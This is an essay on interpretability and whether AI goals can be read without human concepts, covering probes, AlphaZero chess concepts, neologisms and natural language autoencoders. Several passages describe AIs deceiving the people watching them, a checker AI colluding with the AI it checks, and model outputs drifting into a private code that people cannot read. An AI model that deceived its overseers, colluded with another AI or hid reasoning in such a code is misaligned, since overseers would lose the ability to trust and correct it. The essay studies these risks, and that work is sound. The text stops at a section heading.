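# Whether an AI's Goals Can Be Read Without Translating Its Computation into Human Concepts

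## What an inspector reads and whose concepts it reports in

Most of today's AI systems, including language models, are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. Engineers choose the function's general shape and a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down how the finished network should do its work, so engineers can build one without knowing why it behaves as it does. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out by looking inside the network.

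Interest in the field comes partly from worries about safety. Someone deciding whether to rely on an AI would like to know its goals, and watching its behavior may not reveal them. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that an AI that understands its strategic situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive the people watching. An alternative is for an inspector, meaning a person or another AI, to examine the AI's internals to learn what it will do or what its goals are. The AI being examined is called the subject model.

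Inspectors so far have mostly been people, and they have described networks in human terms, saying for example that one part detects French and another tracks whether a speaker is lying. Some argue that this holds the field back, because a network need not divide up the world as people do, and a machine inspector could reason directly with whatever categories the network uses. Others reply that any reader, human or machine, needs an explanation in terms it already has.

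### What is inside a network

A network's weights are the numbers set by training. They determine what the network computes, and they stay the same for every input. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies the list by its weights, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the result on. The list that a layer produces for a particular input is called an activation, and it changes with the input.

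An inspector can record all of these numbers, rerun the network and get exactly the same ones, or change any of them and see what happens to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the result a strange science, in which researchers have perfect measurements of every part and still do not understand the whole. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that explains a network's behaviour by tracing causes through its internals.

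Researchers usually look for features, which are properties of the input or of the network's plan that the network represents and uses, whether or not people have a word for them. Features mostly do not correspond to single weights or single entries in an activation, so researchers have to postulate them and then look for evidence, much as physicists did with subatomic particles.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt from Harding a three-part test for whether an activation represents a property. Let h(x) be the activation that an input x produces, and let Z be a property of the input, such as being in French. First, h(x) must carry information about Z. Second, the network must use that information, so that erasing it makes the network worse at tasks that depend on it. Third, it must be possible for the activation to be wrong about Z. If a researcher copies the relevant part of a French text's activation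 into an English text's activation, the network should predictably start to treat the English text as French.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. It also finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is another network, meant to avoid this second limitation. It learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and expresses each activation as a weighted sum of them, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, in which nearly all the f's are zero. Nobody picks the dictionary entries beforehand. A person or a language model names each entry afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it.

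### What counts as a goal

None of these objects is yet a goal. As a working definition, a goal is the outcome around which a system organises its choices, stated in a form that predicts its choices in new situations. A formal definition is much harder to give. The prediction is the important part. Suppose a routing program always picks the shortest road. It might be minimising distance or fuel, and on flat ground both goals produce the same routes. A list of every route it has chosen would not distinguish them, but someone who wants to predict its routes in the mountains needs to know which goal it has.

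A goal is also defined in terms of particular concepts. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay hosted by the University of Chicago, gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Its model of the world has to contain the concept of a paperclip, or something that plays the same role. To state the goal, an inspector has to find that concept or its equivalent in the subject model and restate it in terms the inspector's audience can use, which is translation whether the audience is human or machine.

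### Three readers

A researcher reads a network to understand it, and she can understand it only in concepts that she has or can acquire.

A reporting AI reads the network on a researcher's behalf. It can work in any terms along the way, but its last step is a report to a person. The Chicago essay predicts that if advanced systems come to use concepts that people lack, people will want automated ways of interpreting them. It also warns that a system explaining its own alien reasoning could easily mislead its audience. A separate reporting AI could mislead the researcher too, since she cannot check the part of its work that was never put into human terms.

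An AI may read another AI to choose its own next move, without reporting what it finds to anyone. Two AIs deciding whether to trust each other are in this position, which game theorists have studied in some detail. Their usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get, say, 3 each; if both defect, they get 1 each; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

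The only change in open-source game theory is that each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before acting. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts model weights among the things that can serve as a program. The simplest example is CliqueBot, which Tennenholtz devised in 2004. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 3 each. If one player submits a different program, the other player's CliqueBot defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

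DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") is more tolerant. It is one of the programs that Critch and colleagues study in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), which prove things about each other's code. DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and it cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Critch and colleagues showed that if the maximum length is large enough, two copies of DupocBot both find the proof and cooperate. This is surprising because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

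Neither program has to know much. CliqueBot compares two strings of characters and needs no concepts. DupocBot proves one statement in formal logic about one action against one opponent. Even less information can be enough. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) proves that agents who see only a single number measuring how similar they are can reach the same cooperative outcomes as agents with full access to each other. Duclaux and colleagues vary the amount of access by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing, which can range from certainty to no information. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more transparency brought more cooperation. They regard this as a hazard because when people set one AI to check another, cooperation between the two is collusion.

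In all of these games, though, the deciding AI learns only what its opponent will do in that game, not what the opponent wants. That is enough for a single choice, but an AI considering a lasting bargain would have to know the other side's goal, because the other side will face situations that nobody listed beforehand.

### The argument for skipping human concepts

No single writer makes the whole argument, but several supply parts of it. It runs as follows.

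1. The weights and the input determine everything a network computes, and an inspector can read every number involved.
2. The features that a network uses need not be ones for which people have concepts.
3. A description short enough for a person to hold in mind leaves out much of what the network does, including parts that matter for safety.
4. A machine inspector does not share the human limits on vocabulary and memory, so it could reason over the network's features as they are.
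5. Therefore a machine inspector could learn what a network aims at without putting anything into human concepts, and would lose information if it tried.

The premise about features is Yudkowsky's. In *AGI Ruin* he describes AI thinking as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", and says that nobody knew what GPT-3 was thinking partly because the matrices are opaque and partly because what lies behind them would not translate well anyway. He gives no measurements to support this judgement. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives more reasons and reaches a more mixed conclusion. It suggests that there may be many workable ways to carve up reality, and that the useful ones for a given task may not be ours. For dogs and chairs, though, there may ultimately be no better scheme than roughly the one people use, whereas in physics and mathematics people keep replacing their own concepts with better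 ones. If that is right, a goal about people or paperclips is more likely to be translatable than one about a quantity in physics that nobody has worked out yet.

The premise about length comes from Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and people would like an explanation of about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and at least a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that such an explanation exists, because the model could then presumably have been far smaller. They add that summaries drop the long tail of odd cases first, and the risks are often in those cases.

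I think this proves less about goals than about behaviour in general.

One sentence can state a chess engine's goal without listing its moves. The point about odd cases still applies, though, because a hidden goal might be apparent only in those cases.

Yudkowsky also describes machines reading machines, as a warning. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, or about probability distributions over it, and he expects people to be excluded because they cannot reason reliably about such code. In his example, people ask an AI that secretly wants paperclips to check the designs of an AI that secretly wants staples. The designer commits itself to share the universe with any checker that approves the designs. Here too the checker verifies this commitment, and the designer need never learn that the checker wants paperclips. *Towards a Law of Iterated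 Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops the idea more technically by proposing formal arguments about networks. Like proofs, these arguments need not make sense to a person as a whole, so they might cover behaviour that has no compact human explanation.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would not accept the conclusion. They propose studying patterns of activity across many neurons, starting from high-level characteristics such as honesty, which are already human concepts.

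### The reply

1. An explanation is always for some reader, and what makes it a good one depends on the concepts the reader already has and on what the reader wants to do with it.
2. A complete list of weights and activations explains nothing by itself. Understanding takes something shorter that captures the regularities.
3. A goal predicts choices only for a reader who can recognise the situations and outcomes that it mentions, so its statement has to use some reader's terms.
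4. A machine inspector has concepts and purposes of its own, which need not match the subject model's.
5. Therefore a machine inspector has to translate too, and dropping human concepts only changes the language into which it translates.

The opening premise comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who call explanations theory-laden and value-laden. Theory-laden means that the best explanation depends on the reader's prior concepts, expectations and sense of what is easy to follow, and value-laden means that it depends on the reader's purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a coarser account than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They share the premise about length with their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which holds that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities.

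They call the hope of understanding networks purely on the networks' own terms unfortunate. Their example is the sparse autoencoder. Anyone who uses one has already assumed that few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in activation space, even though the method seems to find the network's features without such assumptions. A machine inspector that used a sparse autoencoder would make the same two assumptions.

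Their definitions use sets. Let C_M be the concepts a machine understands and C_H the concepts a human interpreter understands. If C_M lies inside C_H, the human can follow everything the machine uses. Otherwise, the remainder, C_M \ C_H, contains machine concepts that people do not natively have, though they could learn some of them with effort or a good explanation. Alien concepts, C_A, are those in the remainder that matter to the machine's computation and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms.

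Whether there are many of them is an open question, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the hopeful answer the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, so long as its implicit explanatory knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. Both forms assume that people have as much time as they need, good explanations, memory aids and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain what an explanatory complexity class is only by analogy with the way any universal computer can simulate any other, and they offer no argument that either form is true. They think mechanistic interpretability is in serious trouble if the weak form is false.

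The same reasoning applies if the reader is a second machine, with concepts C_R, instead of a human. The subject model will again have concepts that the reader lacks, C_M \ C_R, and some of them may resist translation. A concept could then be alien to people and familiar to another network, or the reverse. This argument is weakest when the two machines are nearly the same. A copy of the subject model shares all of its concepts and has nothing to translate, although it may still be unable to find where the network uses them.

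There is also some evidence that a network's numbers alone do not determine a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different parts of one network could reproduce its behaviour, one part had several possible interpretations, and several algorithms fitted the same network equally well in causal tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that each network has a single ideal explanation in terms of its own internal structures. If they are right, the reader's concepts affect only how that explanation is expressed. But if these results hold generally, any reader, human or machine, would also need criteria for choosing among explanations.

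### Three claims that come apart

People who say that an inspector must report "in human terms" can mean that the finding must be put into natural language, that it must be expressed in concepts people have, or that it must be compressed for whoever reads it.

A probe for French outputs a number rather than a sentence, but it depends on a concept that people chose. A newly coined word for a machine concept would be language that doesn't rely on an existing human concept. CliqueBot compares code directly, so it needs no words, concepts or summary of the code. A researcher probably needs human concepts and compression, whether or not she uses words. An AI making a decision has no obvious use for English or human concepts, but whether it needs compression is an open question.

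### Whether a network is code that anyone can reason about

On LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, Marcellino questioned the idea of superintelligences proving things about each other's source code, because that "source code" will probably be a neural network. Formal methods suit programs that somebody wrote in logical steps, and he says it is not at all clear that the same reasoning is computationally feasible on a network. Someone replied that superintelligences might no longer be neural networks, but that leaves the difficulty in place for existing systems.

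*A Common-Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* suggests that superintelligent AIs that began as inscrutable arrays of numbers could work out how to specify their own values formally, then jointly build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of theirs. They would not need to read each other's weights, since both could read the successor, which would be designed to be readable. This assumes that each AI has solved the problem of specifying its own values, a problem people have not solved. Each would also need to know whether the other had stated its values honestly, and the obvious way to check is to read the other's weights.

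DupocBot and the programs it reads are only a few lines long, and most of the literature on such deals acknowledges the gap between programs like these and today's neural networks. *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that, with networks like today's, one AI could verify another's commitment only if interpretability had advanced far enough. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that mutual transparency of this kind has yet to find practical applications.

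The doubt is most serious for an inspector that must prove its answers. An inspector that only needs to be right most of the time has an easier job, and a probe already works this way. Its answers were reliable on the activations its makers tested, but they aren't guaranteed to be right on others.

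## AlphaZero's chess concepts and new words for machine concepts

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. Chess is therefore a convenient place to look for concepts that a machine has and people lack. Human chess concepts are also well documented, because players have been naming ideas such as the fork and the pin for centuries.

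AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses those outputs to explore possible continuations and chooses the most promising line of play. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) showed that many familiar human concepts can be read from the network's activations, although nothing in its training rewarded resemblance to human play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for machine concepts that humans lack, which belong to the set Ayonrinde and Jaburi write as C_M \ C_H. A revised version appeared as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

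### From a preferred line of play to a direction

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in activation space. To find a concept's direction, they compare the line of play that the search selects with a line that it explored and rated worse. If the selected line is better because it has more of some concept, its activations should lie further along that concept's direction.

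Let z⁺ₜ be the activation at one layer after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of the worse line. They look for the vector v with the smallest ‖v‖₁ such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t up to the end of the line.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of v's entries. The researchers keep it small to push most entries to zero, which excludes irrelevant information. The zero vector satisfies these inequalities as printed, so the version they used presumably requires a margin. For plans that are good because they avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. Many vectors would fit a single pair of lines, so they add other worse lines that branch off at later moves. They drop pairs whose lines the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

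Schut and colleagues tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In one late layer, the inequalities held on 99% of unseen cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes from a standard set of puzzles, and 76% for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish. When they pushed activations in the direction of a strategic theme, AlphaZero's network solved more puzzles on that theme, provided the vector was good. This is evidence that the network uses these directions and doesn't merely contain them, but it covers only the labelled themes, so the case for the newly discovered directions is less direct.

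### Teachable and new

To find new concepts, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one noticeably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Many of the resulting vectors represented familiar ideas, and many applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered the vectors twice.

The teachability filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training, which agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. Schut and colleagues trained the pupil to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of those positions and tested it on others. A copy of the pupil given the same training on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. After fifty passes through a small set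 of examples, the concept-trained pupil reached a level that they estimate would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. That figure isn't an estimate of how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable, because many of the candidates were familiar or too specific.

The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with human ones. They ran the network on 17,184 positions from each source and counted the independent directions that each set of activations spans. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 and the human games 7,857, although the raw positions showed no such gap (728 against 730). Then they tried to rebuild each concept vector from k directions taken from each set:

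novelty of v = error using human-game directions − error using AlphaZero-game directions.

They kept a vector only if this number was positive for every k. The filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

They chose a numerical measure partly because any English description would make a new concept sound like old ones. But the measure records the activations that human games produce in AlphaZero's network, which don't fully reflect what grandmasters know. A player may understand an idea but seldom have the chance or the confidence to play it.

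### Four grandmasters and no labels

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all past or current holders of world championship titles. In phase 1, each grandmaster solved puzzles, typically four for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never saw a name or description of any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

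| Grandmaster | Solved in phase 1 | Solved in phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But their tally of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept is treated as one observation, so the gain is probably less than three standard errors above zero. That is still some evidence of learning, but much weaker than the published figure suggests.

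The grandmasters, unlike the pupil networks, had no comparison group. Nobody studied AlphaZero's lines for one group of concepts and then took a test on a different group, so some of the gain could come from learning to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. The scoring may also have hidden some learning, because grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their phase 3 notes and then chose another, which counted as wrong.

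On one concept, a grandmaster improved from 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4. In a phase 1 puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves that bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to advance a pawn, and then retreats it to the square the grandmaster chose. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weaker, and several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice loses. In another puzzle for this concept, a quiet queen move prepares the advance of a pawn that shelters White's king. The grandmaster called that advance "not natural".

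Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what these two positions have in common, and they could teach the concept somewhat better than they could describe it. They describe it roughly as a plan that exploits the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and preventive purposes while improving the placement of White's pieces, and warn that this may miss much of the concept. They also compared the concept's vector with vectors for human concepts and found links to space and to recapturing material.

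Another concept, giving up material for space, seems not to have been learnable in the time available. In phase 1 the grandmaster found AlphaZero's first move but missed a later queen move that was part of the plan. In phase 3 the same player rejected the right pawn move because Black had a reply that kept the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero and human players weigh the same considerations differently, with humans inclined to secure the king early and to count material.

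### Human concepts in a chess transformer

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, a paper in the Creative AI Track of NeurIPS 2025, examines where in a network departures from human concepts occur. Instead of AlphaZero, it studies a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that has 270 million weights and plays at grandmaster level without search. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained three kinds of probe to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, in layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of its 18 layers.

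The best probes reached about 80 to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but by layer 15 accuracy was typically 50 to 65%. Guessing would presumably score around 50%, because a probe only has to tell positions with a concept from positions without it. Lomasov and colleagues also built a set of 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess were less accurate on these positions. Lomasov and colleagues put the drop at 10 to 20%, but the accuracies they list fall by about 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points.

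They conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. The evidence for this is thin. They compared layers within one network, which are earlier and later stages of the same computation rather than weaker and stronger players. A late layer may have discarded information that it no longer needed once the move was nearly settled. The probe that read the whole position did worst of the three, at 57 to 67% on ordinary chess. With enough examples it should have done at least as well as the simpler ones, which suggests that it had too little training data. In AlphaZero, by contrast, the inequalities for strategic themes from the same puzzle collection held in 90 to 92% of unseen cases even in layers close to the output, although this is a different measure on a different network. Failing to find human concepts also doesn't show what the network uses instead.

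### The case for coining words

The grandmasters learned from examples, but researchers need a way to refer to a machine concept when they discuss it with each other. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing neologisms for this purpose. Their premise is that people and machines conceptualise the world differently even where they appear to agree. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call the property sentiment_M, to remind readers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

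A useful word also needs the right level of detail. We have no word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table because it would be too specific to reuse, while "thing" is so general that it tells the listener almost nothing. They apply the same standard to a complete map of a network's parts. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but still don't understand the system in a meaningful way.

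Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely grant that a long enough description in existing English words can convey any concept. But they say that the description would be cumbersome and that people couldn't build on it, as they build "houseboat" and "courthouse" on "house". They have a good case that people need shorter ways to refer to machine concepts. Their title claims more than that, and they haven't shown that English can't express some concepts.

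### Training a word and asking the model what it means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model from Google. A language model's input layer represents each word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding. They added one new word and trained only its embedding, keeping the rest of the model fixed.

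The researchers began with seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery, refusals and wrong answers. For each concept, they took 700 questions and added the request "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank. They paired each question with answers that had the property and answers that lacked it. Training adjusted the new word's embedding to make the answers with the property more likely, so the word got its meaning only from these examples.

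The effect of a new word is (x − b)/(t − b), where b is the model's ordinary score on a property, t is the score of the training answers, and x is the model's score when the prompt contains the word. The average effect over the seven concepts was 92%. Six words had effects between 95% and 105%, but the word for long answers had an effect of only 36%.

Then they asked the model what the words meant. Its training had included no descriptions of them, yet it produced some that fit. It said the word for wrong answers indicated "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". Such a description could be a lucky guess, so they introduced a check called plug-in evaluation, which puts the description into the prompt in place of the word and measures whether the model behaves the same way. To get fuller descriptions, they asked the model twelve questions about each word and had a stronger model,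 Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the answers into one instruction. On average, those instructions had 83% of the full effect, nearly as much as the words themselves.

With this check, nobody has to judge whether a description sounds right. But a description can pass it and still be wrong about the concept. The training answers for the wrong-answer word were factually mistaken or fatally flawed, while the condensed description included instructions to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It scored 127%, because gibberish also counts as a wrong answer. The twelve replies may also display the behaviour themselves, so Gemini could be describing the behaviour in them. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for overusing "like".

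### Words that are synonyms only for the model

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word they had trained to produce single-sentence answers. Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "lack". They thought the experiment had failed but tried "lack" anyway. Ending prompts with "Give me a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Both models come from Google and may share training data, so other companies' models might not respond the same way.

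Single-word synonyms were much weaker than the longer descriptions. The model's first suggestion had 25% of the full effect on average, and its best had 39%. Asking for a "tiny" answer moved the model 24% of the way towards wrong answers, and asking for an "identical" one moved it 57% of the way towards short ones.

Some of these synonyms may come more from the embedding's starting point than from what the model learned. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and the model suggested "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for overusing "like" started from "single", and the model suggested "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", which had almost no effect. "Lack" is harder to explain this way, and it remains the clearest example. An inspector could therefore read a correct report in plain English and dismiss it, as the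 researchers nearly did.

In most of these experiments people chose the concept, so they already knew what the word should mean. Hewitt and colleagues came closer to a machine's own concept in one experiment, where they trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. This property has no ordinary English name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt contained the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later summary of the project, says nobody yet knows when a model can describe what it has learned, and suggests that this may be harder when the concept is less closely tied to particular words.

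### Pupils, answer keys and goals

The grandmaster study is evidence against the claim that a finding must be put into natural language. In her doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, Schut (2025) describes the last stage of such work as translating concepts into a form that people can interpret. For the chess concepts, that form was a few positions with the best continuations, so there was still a translation, though a short one. The study is less informative about whether people must already have the concept. The grandmasters may have acquired new concepts or learned to use old ones in unfamiliar places, and the definition of superhuman knowledge that Schut and colleagues adopt covers both. The researchers found it hard to express in English what the grandmasters learned, but no one established that it was impossible.

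Whether a machine concept can be taught also depends on the learner. Schut and colleagues chose world-class players because they expected the concepts to be just within such players' reach. Language models also differ in how well they learn from examples. When Hewitt and colleagues explained a new word with ten examples in the prompt, and no training, Gemma got 46% of the full effect and Gemini-2.5-Flash got 96%. A person inspecting an AI far more capable than themselves may be closer to Gemma's position, and might learn little from examples chosen for an expert.

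The concepts in these experiments concern ways of winning and are not themselves goals. AlphaZero's goal was never in doubt, since its designers trained it to win. The extraction method identifies what the preferred lines have more of than the rejected ones, which is similar to identifying a goal. But it relied on a search tree that records which alternatives the program considered, and many networks have no such record. Both teaching methods also needed examples of the concept in use. If an AI acts on a hidden aim only in rare circumstances, an inspector may have no such examples.

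When a model explains itself, we also have to ask whether it is cooperating. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, imagine a successor to AlphaZero that teaches its concepts in conversation, working out what the player already understands and designing puzzles to match. They think such dialogue suits models that are trying to help, but that examining a model's internals directly may be better for auditing one that might be deceptive or have hidden goals.

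## How much of a model's internal state survives translation into English

Examining a model's internals directly is difficult because an activation is a list of thousands of numbers, and somebody has to work out what they mean. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two language models to do this. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers, most of whom work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then measured how close the rebuilt activation was to the original. The result indicates how much survived translation, although it is less informative than it first seems.

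### From an activation to a paragraph and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is built from two copies of the subject model. One copy becomes the activation verbalizer, which takes a single activation and writes a text of up to about 500 tokens (words or word fragments). The other becomes the activation reconstructor, which takes only that text and predicts the original activation.

Language models take embeddings as input, so the researchers insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt as an embedding. The prompt is fixed, asks for a description of a vector, and contains one placeholder token. They replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a constant, and the verbalizer responds with four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the subject model's layers up to the one the activation came from, which was about two-thirds of the way through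 in the main Claude experiments. It reads the passages, and a learned linear map turns its last activation into ĥ, an estimate of the original activation h.

Training tries to reduce

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the guess. The average runs over many activations, recorded while the subject model reads mostly ordinary text, and the researchers scale each one to length 1 beforehand. The reconstructor learns by regression, which means that its weights move a little at each step to bring ĥ closer to h. Regression doesn't work for the verbalizer, because it picks discrete words and the error cannot flow back through that choice. The researchers use reinforcement learning instead. The verbalizer tries out descriptions, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

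This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, or even to relate to what the activation represents. The researchers add two things to keep the text readable. One is a warm start for both models before reinforcement learning. They cut passages of text at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Opus receives only the text, not the activations, so the verbalizer's initial vocabulary comes from Opus's guesses about which features another model would use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

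The other addition is a penalty during reinforcement learning that grows as the verbalizer's word choices drift from those it would have made just after the warm start. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

### The fraction of variance explained

The researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

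FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄ regardless of the text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

For example, the four activations (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have mean h̄ = (0, 0). Each is at a squared distance of 1 from h̄, so the denominator in FVE is 1. If their reconstructions have squared errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the average error is 0.3 and FVE is 1 − 0.3/1 = 0.7. This average doesn't show that the fourth reconstruction is hardly better than using h̄.

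The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as much training as the one before.

FVE weights the parts of an activation by how much they vary, not by how much they matter to the model's behaviour, so a score of 0.6 to 0.8 doesn't show that English carries 60 to 80% of what the model had in mind. The missing 20 to 40% could be noise or could include a plan. FVE also covers a single layer, and it does not measure whether anything in the text is true. A reconstructor can even score fairly high without a description. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, whose only input was the last 12 tokens of the text that the model had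 been reading. It reached an FVE of 0.64. One of their NLAs for the same model, which read 12 neighbouring activations at once, reached about 0.8.

### When the text became garbled

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the warm start because, in some early runs without it, the verbalizer's output degenerated into garbled text even though FVE was rising. The reconstructor was evidently using information in text that no person could read.

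So a finding need not be in natural language when the reader is another machine. But the conditions were very favourable, because both networks began as copies of the subject model and then trained together. They started with the same concepts and could develop a shared code during training. A third model that had not taken part in the training might not have been able to decode it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe these runs only briefly and give no scores for them. FVE rose, but it is unclear whether the garbled text ever carried more information than readable text does. Unreadable text also doesn't imply unfamiliar concepts. The two networks may only have agreed on private words for ordinary ideas, as two spies might agree that "kettle" means "French".

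Rebuilding an activation is also different from knowing what it is for. Even if the code had let the reconstructor return every activation exactly, an inspector would have the same numbers as at the start and would still have to work out what the subject model was going to do. A machine inspector might find that easier than a person would, but the garbled runs are not evidence of this, because the reconstructor never had to predict the subject model's behaviour.

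The finished NLAs might still hide a code inside readable English, for instance by giving odd word choices a private meaning. The researchers tested this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing a description to two or three sentences lowered FVE much more, but condensing also discards information. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the plain meaning of the English. However, the quality of the writing declined steadily over training, and the researchers think that with enough optimisation the text would probably become a private code.

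### Changing the English and watching the model

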